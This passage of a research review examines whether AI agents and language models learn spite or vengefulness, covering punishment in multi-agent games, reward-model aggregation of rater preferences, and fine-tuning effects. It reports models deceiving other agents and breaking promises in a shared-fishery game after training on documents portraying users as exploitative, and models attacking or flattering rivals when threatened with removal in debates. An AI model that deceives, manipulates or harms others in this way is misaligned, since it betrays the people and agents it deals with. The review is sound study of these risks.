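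Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses with a price war during training. All four models learned to start price wars, but three did so only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted one. Language models can therefore learn costly punishment when it is profitable, but they may not discover it without help.

### Punishment that stops when it fails

Other researchers design the punishment themselves. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent trains an extra network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It treats those actions as defections and imposes larger fines for the worse ones. It also tracks whether defections are becoming less common. If punishment failed in 3 of the last 10 periods, for example, the agent punishes the next defection with a probability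 of only 0.7.

This is the opposite of vengefulness as the Center on Long-Term Risk defines it. But the researchers wrote this restraint into the rule, so the agents did not discover it themselves. Removing it hardly changed the total reward agents earned from the games, but that total excludes the fines and the cost of imposing them, which the restraint is supposed to reduce.

One method that Tang and colleagues used for comparison tries to support cooperation by giving agents a bonus for punishing violations of group norms. They tested it in a game where two agents collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. Both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins, because they earned bonuses for punishment even when nobody had done anything wrong.

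### Threats that training never tests

A punishment that nobody triggers, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of faulty generalization, can be far harsher than it needs to be. Suppose two agents each earn 3 per round by cooperating. An agent that cheats earns 5 in that round, and both earn 1 in every round of punishment that follows. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, because the cheater gains 2 and then loses 4. The harshest version, which game theorists call a "grim trigger", punishes a single instance of cheating for the rest of the game.

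As long as both agents cooperate, they each earn 3 per round under either rule, so training cannot favour either one. The payoffs differ only when cooperation breaks down, for example after a mistaken move or when a new partner has other habits. With 100 rounds left, each agent then loses 4 under the two-round rule and 200 under the grim rule.

Agents could acquire the grim rule early in training, when partners cheat often and a severe response earns more reward, and keep it after the cheating stops. The rule is less likely to survive if agents sometimes act at random during training. Leibo and colleagues' agents still chose one action in ten at random at the end of training. Such moves would repeatedly trigger the grim threat, and the agent carrying it out would lose reward each time. The danger is greatest when agents train with almost no mistakes and later meet partners who make them.

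Tran and Yu's experiment supports the premise that models can behave badly wrong in situations that did not arise in training. The rival that copied the model's last price never cut first, so the models trained against it had no practice in responding to price cuts. When the researchers forced a cut, these models did nothing. That response was too mild, and there is still no clear example of one that is too harsh. Researchers could find one the same way, by forcing a small defection and checking whether the punishment lasts longer than deterrence requires.

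### Whether any agent valued the harm itself

None of these experiments shows that agents came to value harm for its own sake without being rewarded for it. Vriend's firms had no preferences. The apple gatherers attacked when doing so got them apples, and the language models matched price cuts because training had rewarded it. In the button test and the coin game, agents did pursue harm or punishment as an end, but researchers had put it into the reward.

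Convincing evidence of spite would require agents trained or selected only on their own earnings. After training, they would have to give up some of those earnings to harm a rival when doing so could not help them, for instance in the last moments of a game with unlimited apples. The rival would also have to be poorer than they are, to rule out envy.

Even then, the agent might only be repeating a habit. To check this, researchers could replace the beam with two unfamiliar buttons, one that destroys the rival's apples and one that destroys apples belonging to nobody, and make the agent give up some reward to press either. If it pressed only the first, it would be pursuing the rival's loss by new means, which a habit of firing a beam wouldn't explain.

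Researchers can inspect the motive more directly when rewards are evolved, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. If selection on individual earnings produced a network whose reward fell whenever another agent earned more, even when that agent was far behind, the network would in effect have a negative w that nobody designed.

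## Language models in allocation and punishment games

Language models learn mostly from text and from people's ratings of their answers, so they could learn to prefer harming rivals even without facing a rival in training. To test for this preference, researchers describe a game in words and ask the model to choose. The wording strongly affects the choice. Most of the harm researchers have recorded came after the prompt announced a contest, or in games where punishment was the only way to affect other players.

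### A points game between two models

In *neuralFOMO* (2025), Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues asked eight models to choose among four options, each of which gave points to both the model and a peer, another language model. After its first choice, each model learned whether it was slightly ahead of the peer, far ahead, slightly behind or far behind, and could switch. It then learned which option the peer had chosen, and could switch again. The researchers invented the peer's choices so they could test all 16 combinations of standing and peer choice for every pair of models.

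They used three tables of options. This is one of them:

| Option | Model gets | Peer gets | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A self-interested model chooses A. Choosing B gives up 1 point to take 6 from the peer, which a model would do if its weight w on the peer's points were below about −0.17. But an envious model might also choose B, because A leaves it 2 points behind. It would do so if alpha were above 0.5 and beta were zero. A model whose only goal was to come first might choose B too.

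C and D are more revealing because a model that takes B is already ahead, so neither envy nor concern for rank gives it a reason to give up 2 more points to take another 3 from the peer. Choosing C over B would require a w below −0.67, and choosing D over C would require a w below −0.75.

Meta's Llama-4-Maverick was the most destructive model. With this table, it started with moderate choices and then moved to ones that made the peer lose many points, even when Llama also lost points. The researchers described Mistral-Small-3.2 as the most cooperative and reported that it explained its choices in terms of fairness and mutual benefit.

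Llama's choices look like spite, but a model trying to win a contest would make the same choices, because D gives the largest lead. The researchers describe the first choice as free of competitive information, but the instructions before it presented the game as a 100-point evaluation, which in effect made it a contest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet justified taking a small lead as reasonable "in a competitive evaluation".

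One transcript is harder to explain as playing to win. In a game with another of the tables, Qwen3-30B first chose A, then switched to C after the peer made an aggressive move. The switch cost Qwen3-30B 4 points. B would have given it the same lead as C, with 3 more points for both players. Either the model chose C to make the peer lose those 3 points, perhaps in retaliation, or it overlooked B.

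### A score that runs backwards

Ramamoorthy and colleagues summarise the choices with three scores. They describe the "self-first" score as a measure of how much a model prioritises its own points, but its formula is

(most points on offer − points taken) / (most points on offer − fewest points on offer)

This score is 0 when a model takes as many points as it can and 1 when it takes as few as it can. The formula is printed as intended. In the table with options (5, 7), (4, 2), (1, −1) and (−3, −5), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always took (4, 2), which gives (5 − 4)/(5 + 3), or 0.125, the score the researchers report for both. The researchers call Llama-4-Maverick highly self-interested in this table, but its score means that it gave up points.

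The table shown above has a similar problem. The researchers call it the "increasing gap" table and say that taking more points also widens the lead. As printed, however, the model gets fewer points with every step that widens the lead.

The contrast with Mistral-Small is also shaky. The researchers call Mistral cooperative because it reliably took (4, 2), but they treat the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as a sign that ethical language can mask competition. Models that always choose the same option get the same scores, so Mistral can have scored lower than those two only if it sometimes took (5, 7), which the researchers don't mention. The safest conclusion is that one model, in a contest, gave up points to take more from its peer, while several others settled for a small lead.

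### What models write about their own envy

The same researchers gave models four questionnaires about envy and related feelings, adapted from ones for people. The answers show what a model writes about itself, not what it would give up to harm a peer. On one questionnaire, models rated how strongly they felt about being outdone by another model, and their averages ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. Gemini 2.0 Flash called a cleverer rival's success "infuriating" and wrote that it would look for weaknesses to exploit.

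The wording of the items encourages this sort of answer. One begins "It eats me up inside when", so a model that accepts the premise has to write as someone who feels envy.

The models' ratings also don't match their choices. GPT-5-mini gave the most envious answers on this questionnaire but was unremarkable in the points game, while Llama-4-Maverick gave moderate answers and was the most destructive player. On a questionnaire about envy at work, Llama's ratings of threat had a correlation of −0.68 with the human pattern, so they were roughly the reverse of it. This was the strongest correlation, and the researchers see a better match on this questionnaire than on the first.

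### Generous offers and low demands

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated envy and guilt from the choices of Google's Gemma-7B. They had the model play both roles in the ultimatum game with sums from 2 to 10, repeating each version 100 times. They derived the envy parameter, alpha, from the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time, and the guilt parameter, beta, from its average offer.

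Gemma's alpha, which measures aversion to being behind, was 0.454, and its beta, which measures aversion to being ahead, was 0.542. The paper cites typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha and 0.2 to 0.3 for beta, so Gemma, unlike most people, appears more averse to being ahead than to being behind. A player with Gemma's values would choose (5, 7) over (4, 1), where the first number is its own payoff, because the utilities are about 4.09 and 2.37.

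Both estimates are rough. As a responder, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Someone who accepts 1 out of 10 gets 8 less than the proposer, so their alpha can be at most 0.125. An alpha of 0.454 is therefore too high for a responder who accepts such offers when the sums are large. Beta could also be too high, since a selfish proposer might offer nearly half for fear of rejection.

In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the split, so fear of rejection cannot explain giving. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o gave away 49.6% of its money on average. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave 42%, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, gave 27.6%. This giving is the opposite of what a negative w predicts.

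Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently predict how models played three social dilemmas. Using such measurements to predict behaviour in other games would therefore be risky.

### Punishment, deserved and undeserved

Generous models may still punish other players. Li and Shirado let models pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model itself or with someone else. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials when someone else was the victim but in only 13 when it was the victim, the opposite of what a vengeful player would do. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time, whether or not it was the victim.

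Models punish less when they can also reward. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a public goods game in which a token could add 1 to another member's earnings or remove 3. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The models' ratio of punishments to rewards ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of o3-mini, which was run only once. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, people also destroyed less when they had the option to be kind.

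In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo gave models no such option. The players were models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. They played Herrmann and colleagues' public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds, and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. These are the increases in punishment that a member received for each extra token contributed:

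| Parameters (billions) | All rounds | First round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Across all rounds, three of the six models punished generous members more, as some people did in Muscat and Athens. Envy cannot explain this, because members who contribute more keep less for themselves and finish the round poorer than the others. An envious player would punish the low contributors.

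Revenge explains much of this pattern in people, but the 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models showed it in the first round, before anyone had punished them. In later rounds, Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment a model received and the punishment it gave in the next round. This is weaker evidence against revenge than it seems, because the printed prompt for the punishment decision lists only what each member contributed in that round, so the model had no record of having been punished.

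The pattern may be an error. It is missing in the 3-billion-parameter model, reversed in the 32-billion model, and changes direction after the first round in the 7-billion model. It also shifted considerably when Teo changed the wording from "punish" to "deduct", "charge" or "assign points" without changing the payoffs. Teo therefore treats it as a secondary observation that needs replication.

Small models could punish high contributors simply because they copy numbers from the prompt. The prompt lists each member's contribution, such as 14, 8 and 11, and asks for a punishment from 0 to 10 for each. A model that echoes the listed numbers will give the largest punishment to the largest contributor. The smaller models also showed other signs of misunderstanding the game, such as contributing more when the prompt described it as a competition. Researchers could test for copying by listing what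 each member kept instead of what they contributed. A model that copies would then punish low contributors most, while one that punishes generosity would still punish high contributors most.

### When losers are removed

Models can also harm rivals with words. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues had four leading models answer questions together over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another language model rated the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on peers and flattery, and the researchers combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score. In some runs, they added a judge that commented on the quality of each answer after every round.

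| | Ordinary debate | Loser removed | Loser removed, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-competition, search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Over-competition, research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Over-competition, persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, search questions | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Factuality, persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threat raised over-competition most on tasks with no correct answer, where a model cannot win by being right. The judge reduced over-competition on every task and made the essays more factual, but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the models converge too early and discouraged the guessing necessary for hard searches.

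These results are stronger evidence of ambition than of spite. Boasting was the most common behaviour, and it doesn't take anything from a rival. Attacking peers could help a model win and required no sacrifice. When the judge favoured particular models regardless of their answers, the models turned to flattery and became less aggressive, as would be expected if they had attacked their peers to win rather than to hurt them.

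In questionnaires after the debate, models that learned they had lost praised their opponents more than 90% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro won, it criticised its opponents in about 60% of cases.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that models tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum. They did so in a game about sharing network resources and in a market game like the one between the two spiteful firms. In the market game, spiteful firms would have moved away from the Nash equilibrium in the opposite direction, by overproducing.

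### Models that expect the worst of people

Training text can also change how a model treats others, even if the text contains no games. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of invented news articles, research papers and forum posts about people who use AI. The sets described the same tasks, but in one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them.

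The copies trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text.

Kumar and colleagues then had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player can return any amount of it. In one version, the model saw ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The suspicious copies sent that player $0.08 on average. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

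This is good evidence against general spite. The other participant still received any money the device didn't return, so a model that wanted people to have less would have sent nothing in either version. The suspicious copies seem to have been unwilling to let a person cheat them. The difference was smaller in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

The suspicious copies did more damage in a fishing game. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month. Groups of five agents without the special training lasted all 12 months. When a suspicious copy replaced one of the five, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and they survived 3.7 months on average. The copy took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. In every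 run it planned in private to mislead the others, and it broke most of the promises it made about its next catch.

The prompt had told each agent to maximise its own long-term income, so the harm was meant to serve that goal, but it was a poor way to earn money. In one run that Kumar and colleagues describe, the newcomer took 30 tons in the first month, planned to take 12 in each of the next two, and took 15 in the fourth, when the lake collapsed. If it followed that plan, it took about 69 tons in total, compared with the 120 it could have had by taking 10 a month for a year. An agent with a strongly negative w might accept such a loss, but so would one that expected the others to empty the lake first, and the newcomer had learned from its training to expect that of people.

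Models without this training tend to err in the other direction. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had models judge a doctor who reports a colleague's insurance fraud. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, attributed less desire to harm the colleague to the doctor than people did. With a similar story about an insurance employee, Google's Gemma 4 12B suggested such a motive in at most 1% of its own explanations, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's. That share rose to between 55% and 93% when the researchers added a grudge to the story, so the model can recognise malice when given a reason for it.

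### Which models researchers have tested

Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are the newest models in any of these experiments, but Wu and Shi tested only how these models read other people's motives. Several other 2026 studies measure cooperation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) covers 10,000 pairs of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with models such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies models that share a resource and classifies their reasoning by how they weigh their own outcomes against others'. Its categories leave out the competitive type, in which a player seeks the largest possible lead.

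| Study | Newest or largest models tested | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ramamoorthy and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, Llama-4-Maverick | Give up points to reduce a peer's |
| Corazzini and colleagues | Gemma-7B | Make and reject offers |
| Li and Shirado | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, DeepSeek-R1 | Give money, punish non-cooperators |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 | Reward or punish group members |
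| Teo | Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters | Punish any group member |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Attack rivals in debate |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B | Send money, share a fishery |
| Wu and Shi | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Judge someone else's motives |

No published money-burning experiment appears to use language models as players. The closest substitute is the points game in *neuralFOMO*, which tested only models from 2025 or earlier. No comparable test of relative payoffs seems to exist for models released in 2026.

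Results from older models are a poor guide to newer ones, because behaviour in these games can differ sharply even between models from the same company. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and o1 in 16.

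## What reward models can learn from human preference data

Human ratings shape a language model through a reward model, which combines many people's judgments into one score. Combining them nearly removes a preference held by only a minority of raters, but can greatly amplify one held by a narrow majority. The number of spiteful people therefore matters less than whether most raters favour a harmful answer to at least some requests.

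### How one score combines many raters

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will choose one response over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. If A gets a share p of the choices, the lead that makes those choices most probable is

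ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a user asks for advice about a noisy neighbour. One response suggests a friendly talk, and the other suggests ways to make the neighbour miserable. If 20% of raters favour the vengeful response and every rater chooses the response they favour 90% of the time, the friendly response gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the choices and leads by 1.05 in log-odds. If every rater favoured it, it would get 90% of the choices and lead by 2.20, so the minority roughly halves the lead but doesn't reverse it.

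The 20% figure is an assumption. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimated that a third of people put a negative weight on another person's payoff, but only a few per cent destroyed someone else's money unprovoked in the best-controlled experiments.

If the user describes someone who swindled them and 60% of raters favour revenge, the vengeful response gets 58% of the choices, and its learned reward is 0.32 higher than the other response's.

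When developers then train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the ideal result of this training:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score / penalty coefficient)

With a coefficient of 0.1, a lead of 0.32 multiplies the odds of the vengeful response by about 25. If the original model gave that response 5% of the time, the trained model would give it 57% of the time. The same calculation for other shares of raters gives:

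| Raters who favour revenge | Choices the vengeful response gets | Its lead | What training does to its odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 | divides them by 3.5 billion |
| 20% | 26% | −1.05 | divides them by 35,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | nothing |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | multiplies them by 25 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.05 | multiplies them by 35,000 |

Training in practice doesn't reach this ideal, but it moves the model towards it. The spiteful 20% clearly affect the reward model's scores but have almost no effect on the trained model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues cite a proof by Xiao and colleagues that standard training favours dominant preferences in this way, an effect known as "preference collapse".

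A minority's strong preference can outweigh a majority's weak one. Suppose the 80% of people who favour peace choose the peaceful response only 55% of the time, because both responses seem fine to them, while the 20% who favour revenge choose the vengeful response 99% of the time. The vengeful response then gets 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 56%, of the choices. The formula cannot represent two groups who disagree, so the result looks like a mild preference for revenge shared by everyone.

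In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to the assumption that any preference can be measured as a number. They note that a minority of economists think preferences are too hard to measure this way, partly because people also have preferences about each other's preferences.

### What raters have at stake

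Hired raters usually earn the same whichever response they choose, so many of the motives behind money burning are unlikely to affect their choices. Nobody in the conversation can attack the rater, and the rater can't get ahead of anyone by choosing a particular response. Raters also have little reason for envy, because their own situation is not part of the conversation.

Envy would also partly cancel out in a combined score. If every rater wanted to be the richest, no response could satisfy them all. But resentment of a group such as billionaires could remain in the score, because most raters can share it.

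A rater's desire for retribution doesn't depend on the rater's own position. Some participants in Yamagishi and colleagues' study paid to punish people who had wronged someone else. A rater who reads about a swindler is also a third party, and can approve of revenge without paying anything. Raters who have nothing in common can still agree that the swindler deserves to suffer.

Reward models can also learn hostility to an outgroup if most raters belong to the same side. Raters drawn mainly from an ethnic majority, for example, might share a prejudice against a minority. Hostility between political parties would largely cancel out if both parties had equal numbers of raters.

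These arguments make retribution the kind of spite most likely to pass from raters to reward models, but two features of the data limit this. Developers write guidelines for raters about goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as Christian, Kirk and colleagues describe in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), so a rater who privately favours revenge may still mark down a vengeful response as harmful. Requests about wrongdoers may also be rare in some datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted conversations in which users made claims, and found that those in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, were mostly about facts. Another dataset, Community Alignment, had a larger share about morality, relationships and how users saw themselves.

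Some evidence suggests that raters dislike hostility in general. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the responses that raters chose were slightly more joyful and loving, and the ones they rejected were slightly angrier. More toxic responses were also more likely to lose, although chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. This is only weak evidence about how raters view retribution, since a calm and polite response can still recommend revenge.

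### When users rate their own conversations

Some preference data come from users instead of hired raters. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. These voters do have something at stake, because they want the models to do what they asked.

*EvalTree* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena votes in which an automated filter had flagged one response as toxic and not the other. The toxic response won 51% of these votes, the other response won 28%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the toxic response won about 64% of the votes, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.60. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, training on these votes alone would multiply the odds of a toxic response to such requests by about 390.

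Most votes for the toxic response were probably not malicious, because the non-toxic response was often a refusal and many voters were choosing an answer over no answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a similar pattern in users' comments. Users tended to praise a model when it went along with an improper request, and many of them were trying to persuade it to ignore its safety rules.

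Arena votes also differ from other ratings more generally. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared them with two other datasets and found that arena voters, unlike the other raters, did not seem to favour politer responses. Arena voters also showed little or no preference for less harmful responses. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed more than 7,500 user-rated conversations and found that people who wrote more toxic requests also rated toxic responses more highly.

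Envy is therefore more likely to influence the votes when the person making the request is also the rater. Someone who asks for a way to humiliate a richer rival will probably vote for the response that provides one. Other users will have different rivals, or none, but their votes will share an approval of models that do as they are told. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to favour helping users with their spite. That is dangerous for the victims, but it would not give the language model a preference for anyone to be worse off when no user has asked for it.

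### Labels that the reward model overrides

No published study appears to have measured spite directly in a reward model. The closest evidence comes from audits of related traits, such as harmlessness and social bias.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 response pairs, with the values those labels were supposed to teach. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated how much each feature added to the scores of two public reward models, only one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF.

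Being harmless lowered a response's score by 0.85 in the model without this training and raised it by 2.09 in the trained model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2.09 means a harmless response would beat an otherwise identical harmful one 89% of the time.

Such a strong general effect could outweigh a narrow majority for revenge. A reward model learns from all its data at once, so if requests about wrongdoers are rare, it will score the responses mostly by what it has learned elsewhere. A response that recommends slashing someone's tyres resembles many others that raters rejected as harmful, so the model is more likely to learn to favour retribution when it takes a respectable form, such as reporting a cheating colleague to the boss purely to see them suffer.

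The trained model also disagreed with many individual labels. In 26% of pairs, it gave the higher score to the response the rater had rejected. When GPT-4 Turbo judged one response better, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both reward models had agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both had disagreed. This suggests that some labels were mistaken or unusual by the standards of the rest of the data, and that the reward model overrode them. It would probably override a few scattered spiteful labels too.

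Much of the disagreement could also be noise, since GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. In such pairs, a minor feature can determine which response scores higher. Eloquence added 0.81 to a response's score in the trained model. If the scores in the neighbour example were on the same scale, making the vengeful response more eloquent would cut the peaceful one's lead from 1.05 to 0.24. Without the spiteful minority, the lead would still be 1.39 after the same change.

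### Low scores for groups of people

Audits have found what looks like direct evidence of only one kind of spite, hostility toward outgroups. Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (a token is a word, part of a word or another short piece of text) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Love" and "freedom" scored high. One model gave its lowest scores to slurs and to words for murder and rape, but also to "blacks". Another gave low scores to "homosexuals" and to broken fragments of computer code.

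The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had voted on pairs of items from a list of more than 7,000, choosing the one they ranked higher. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The website's users were volunteers and may not represent the public, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss for that reason alone.

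One result suggests that the low scores come from clumsy training against hate speech rather than from learned hostility. For one of the models, the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring short answers to "greatest thing ever" and to "worst thing ever", and both searches turned up the word "Jews" next to fragments of code. A reward model that had learned hostility should give that word a high score as an answer to the second question, while one that marks down any mention of the group would give it a low score both times. Christian and colleagues suggest that the word scores low because the names of such groups appear disproportionately often in responses that raters rejected as unsafe. The code fragments must have lowered the scores too, so this single result is only suggestive.

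The reward models were also worse at ranking bad things than good ones. The correlation between their rankings and people's, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.19 for the 100 things people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking raters which response is better, and never which is worse, makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. If so, a reward model might score a kind answer well above a cruel one but give a harsh punishment and a far harsher one nearly the same score.

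Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, five of them in detail, on pairs of sentences, one following a stereotype and the other going against it. The five models scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 52% to 67% of the gender pairs, depending on the model. For religion, all five more often favoured the sentence that went against the stereotype. Four did the same for race, and the fifth was almost exactly even.

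If reward models directly absorbed raters' hostility to outgroups, we would expect to see it on race and religion. Of 16 dedicated reward models, seven favoured racial stereotypes and seven opposed them. The seven that opposed them were also the seven ranked highest on a standard benchmark, so the reassuring result is limited to strong models. Stereotyping also needn't involve ill will, so the test could miss a reward model that favours harming a group without stereotyping it.

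The same researchers used short stories in which a character can pursue a goal by either following or breaking an unstated social norm. The five models scored the norm-following action higher in 88% to 95% of cases. This is good evidence that they recognise ordinary decency, but weaker evidence about revenge, which many people regard as following a norm.

Small changes in prompt wording can also change the result greatly. On one set of everyday moral judgments, the largest of the five models favoured the acceptable action in only 39% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to the prompt, the figure rose to 99.6%. A single test that appeared to find spite in a reward model would therefore be weak evidence until someone repeated it with other wording.

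### Values that no rater expressed

A reward model can also have values that did not come from its raters. Developers usually build one by taking a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and training it further on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original model remains after this training.

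One study compared ten leading reward models, each based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored possible one-word answers to 54 questions about the best or worst things in the world. The study compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with those for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When the question was about something good, the Llama models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked relationship words higher. On average, five of the Gemma models' top ten answers were about relationships and none were about achievement.

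The underlying language models showed the same difference before any training on ratings. To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It became small when they used around 100,000 comparisons or more. But models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000, and a large gap remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000, possibly because their method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

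None of these words measures spite, and valuing success is not the same as wanting others to fail. But the experiment shows that unbiased ratings don't guarantee an unbiased reward model. If one language model has learned from its training text to link justice with suffering more strongly than another has, a reward model built on it may keep some of that link. The risk is greatest where the preference data contain few relevant comparisons, because training then does little to change what the model has already learned.

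This also limits what one can learn by auditing the raters. If a reward model scores revenge highly, that preference may come from its raters or from the text used to train the original language model. Training two reward models on the same ratings but starting from different language models, as these researchers did, would help to tell which.

### Whether training on ratings removes retaliation

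Ratings record what people approve of, and people don't approve of everything they do. Someone who would turn down an insulting offer in anger might still advise a stranger to take the money. If raters judge this way, training on their ratings should make language models less vengeful than people.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether this training makes models worse at predicting people. They used 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developers had trained further to be a useful assistant (post-training). The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to a certain point, then compared the probabilities it assigned to each possible move with the human player's actual move. The data covered 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

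The base model predicted people better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games that people played only once, the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71. Which model predicted better also changed within single games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted people better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32, but from the second round onwards, base models did better in 82 and post-trained models in four. Telling the models to play as a selfish or emotional person made little difference.

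The researchers conclude that post-training suppresses behaviour that people show but would not endorse, such as bluffing and retaliation. Their results fit this explanation, because nobody can retaliate before the other player has done anything. But players also use earlier rounds to learn what their opponent is like, and the results don't separate this from retaliation. A sharper comparison would include only moves made straight after a betrayal or an insulting offer, and test whether post-trained models underestimate how often people retaliate.

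Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the same overall effect in a far larger dataset of about 26 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments, including repeated two-player games and a public goods game. Post-trained models predicted the responses less well than their base models did in almost every comparison. For models trained to follow instructions, the average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it has grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

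Post-training reduced accuracy in every area of psychology, but most in reasoning and language tasks, so the loss of spite or retaliation probably doesn't explain much of the overall effect. In reasoning tasks, for example, post-training may remove human mistakes.

Neither study isolates the effect of the reward model, because post-training usually also includes imitation of example answers and, for some models, practice on problems with known solutions. Predicting that a person will take revenge is also different from taking it. The studies do show that models move away from human behaviour in settings where people have a chance to retaliate, which is the opposite of what one would expect if ratings were a major source of vengefulness.

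The direction of the effect depends on what developers train a model to match. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in experiments. It predicted people's behavior on new tasks better by 0.28 standard deviations. Such training could bring retaliation back, because it rewards a model for matching what people did, whether or not anyone approves of it.

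### Imitated text as a rival source

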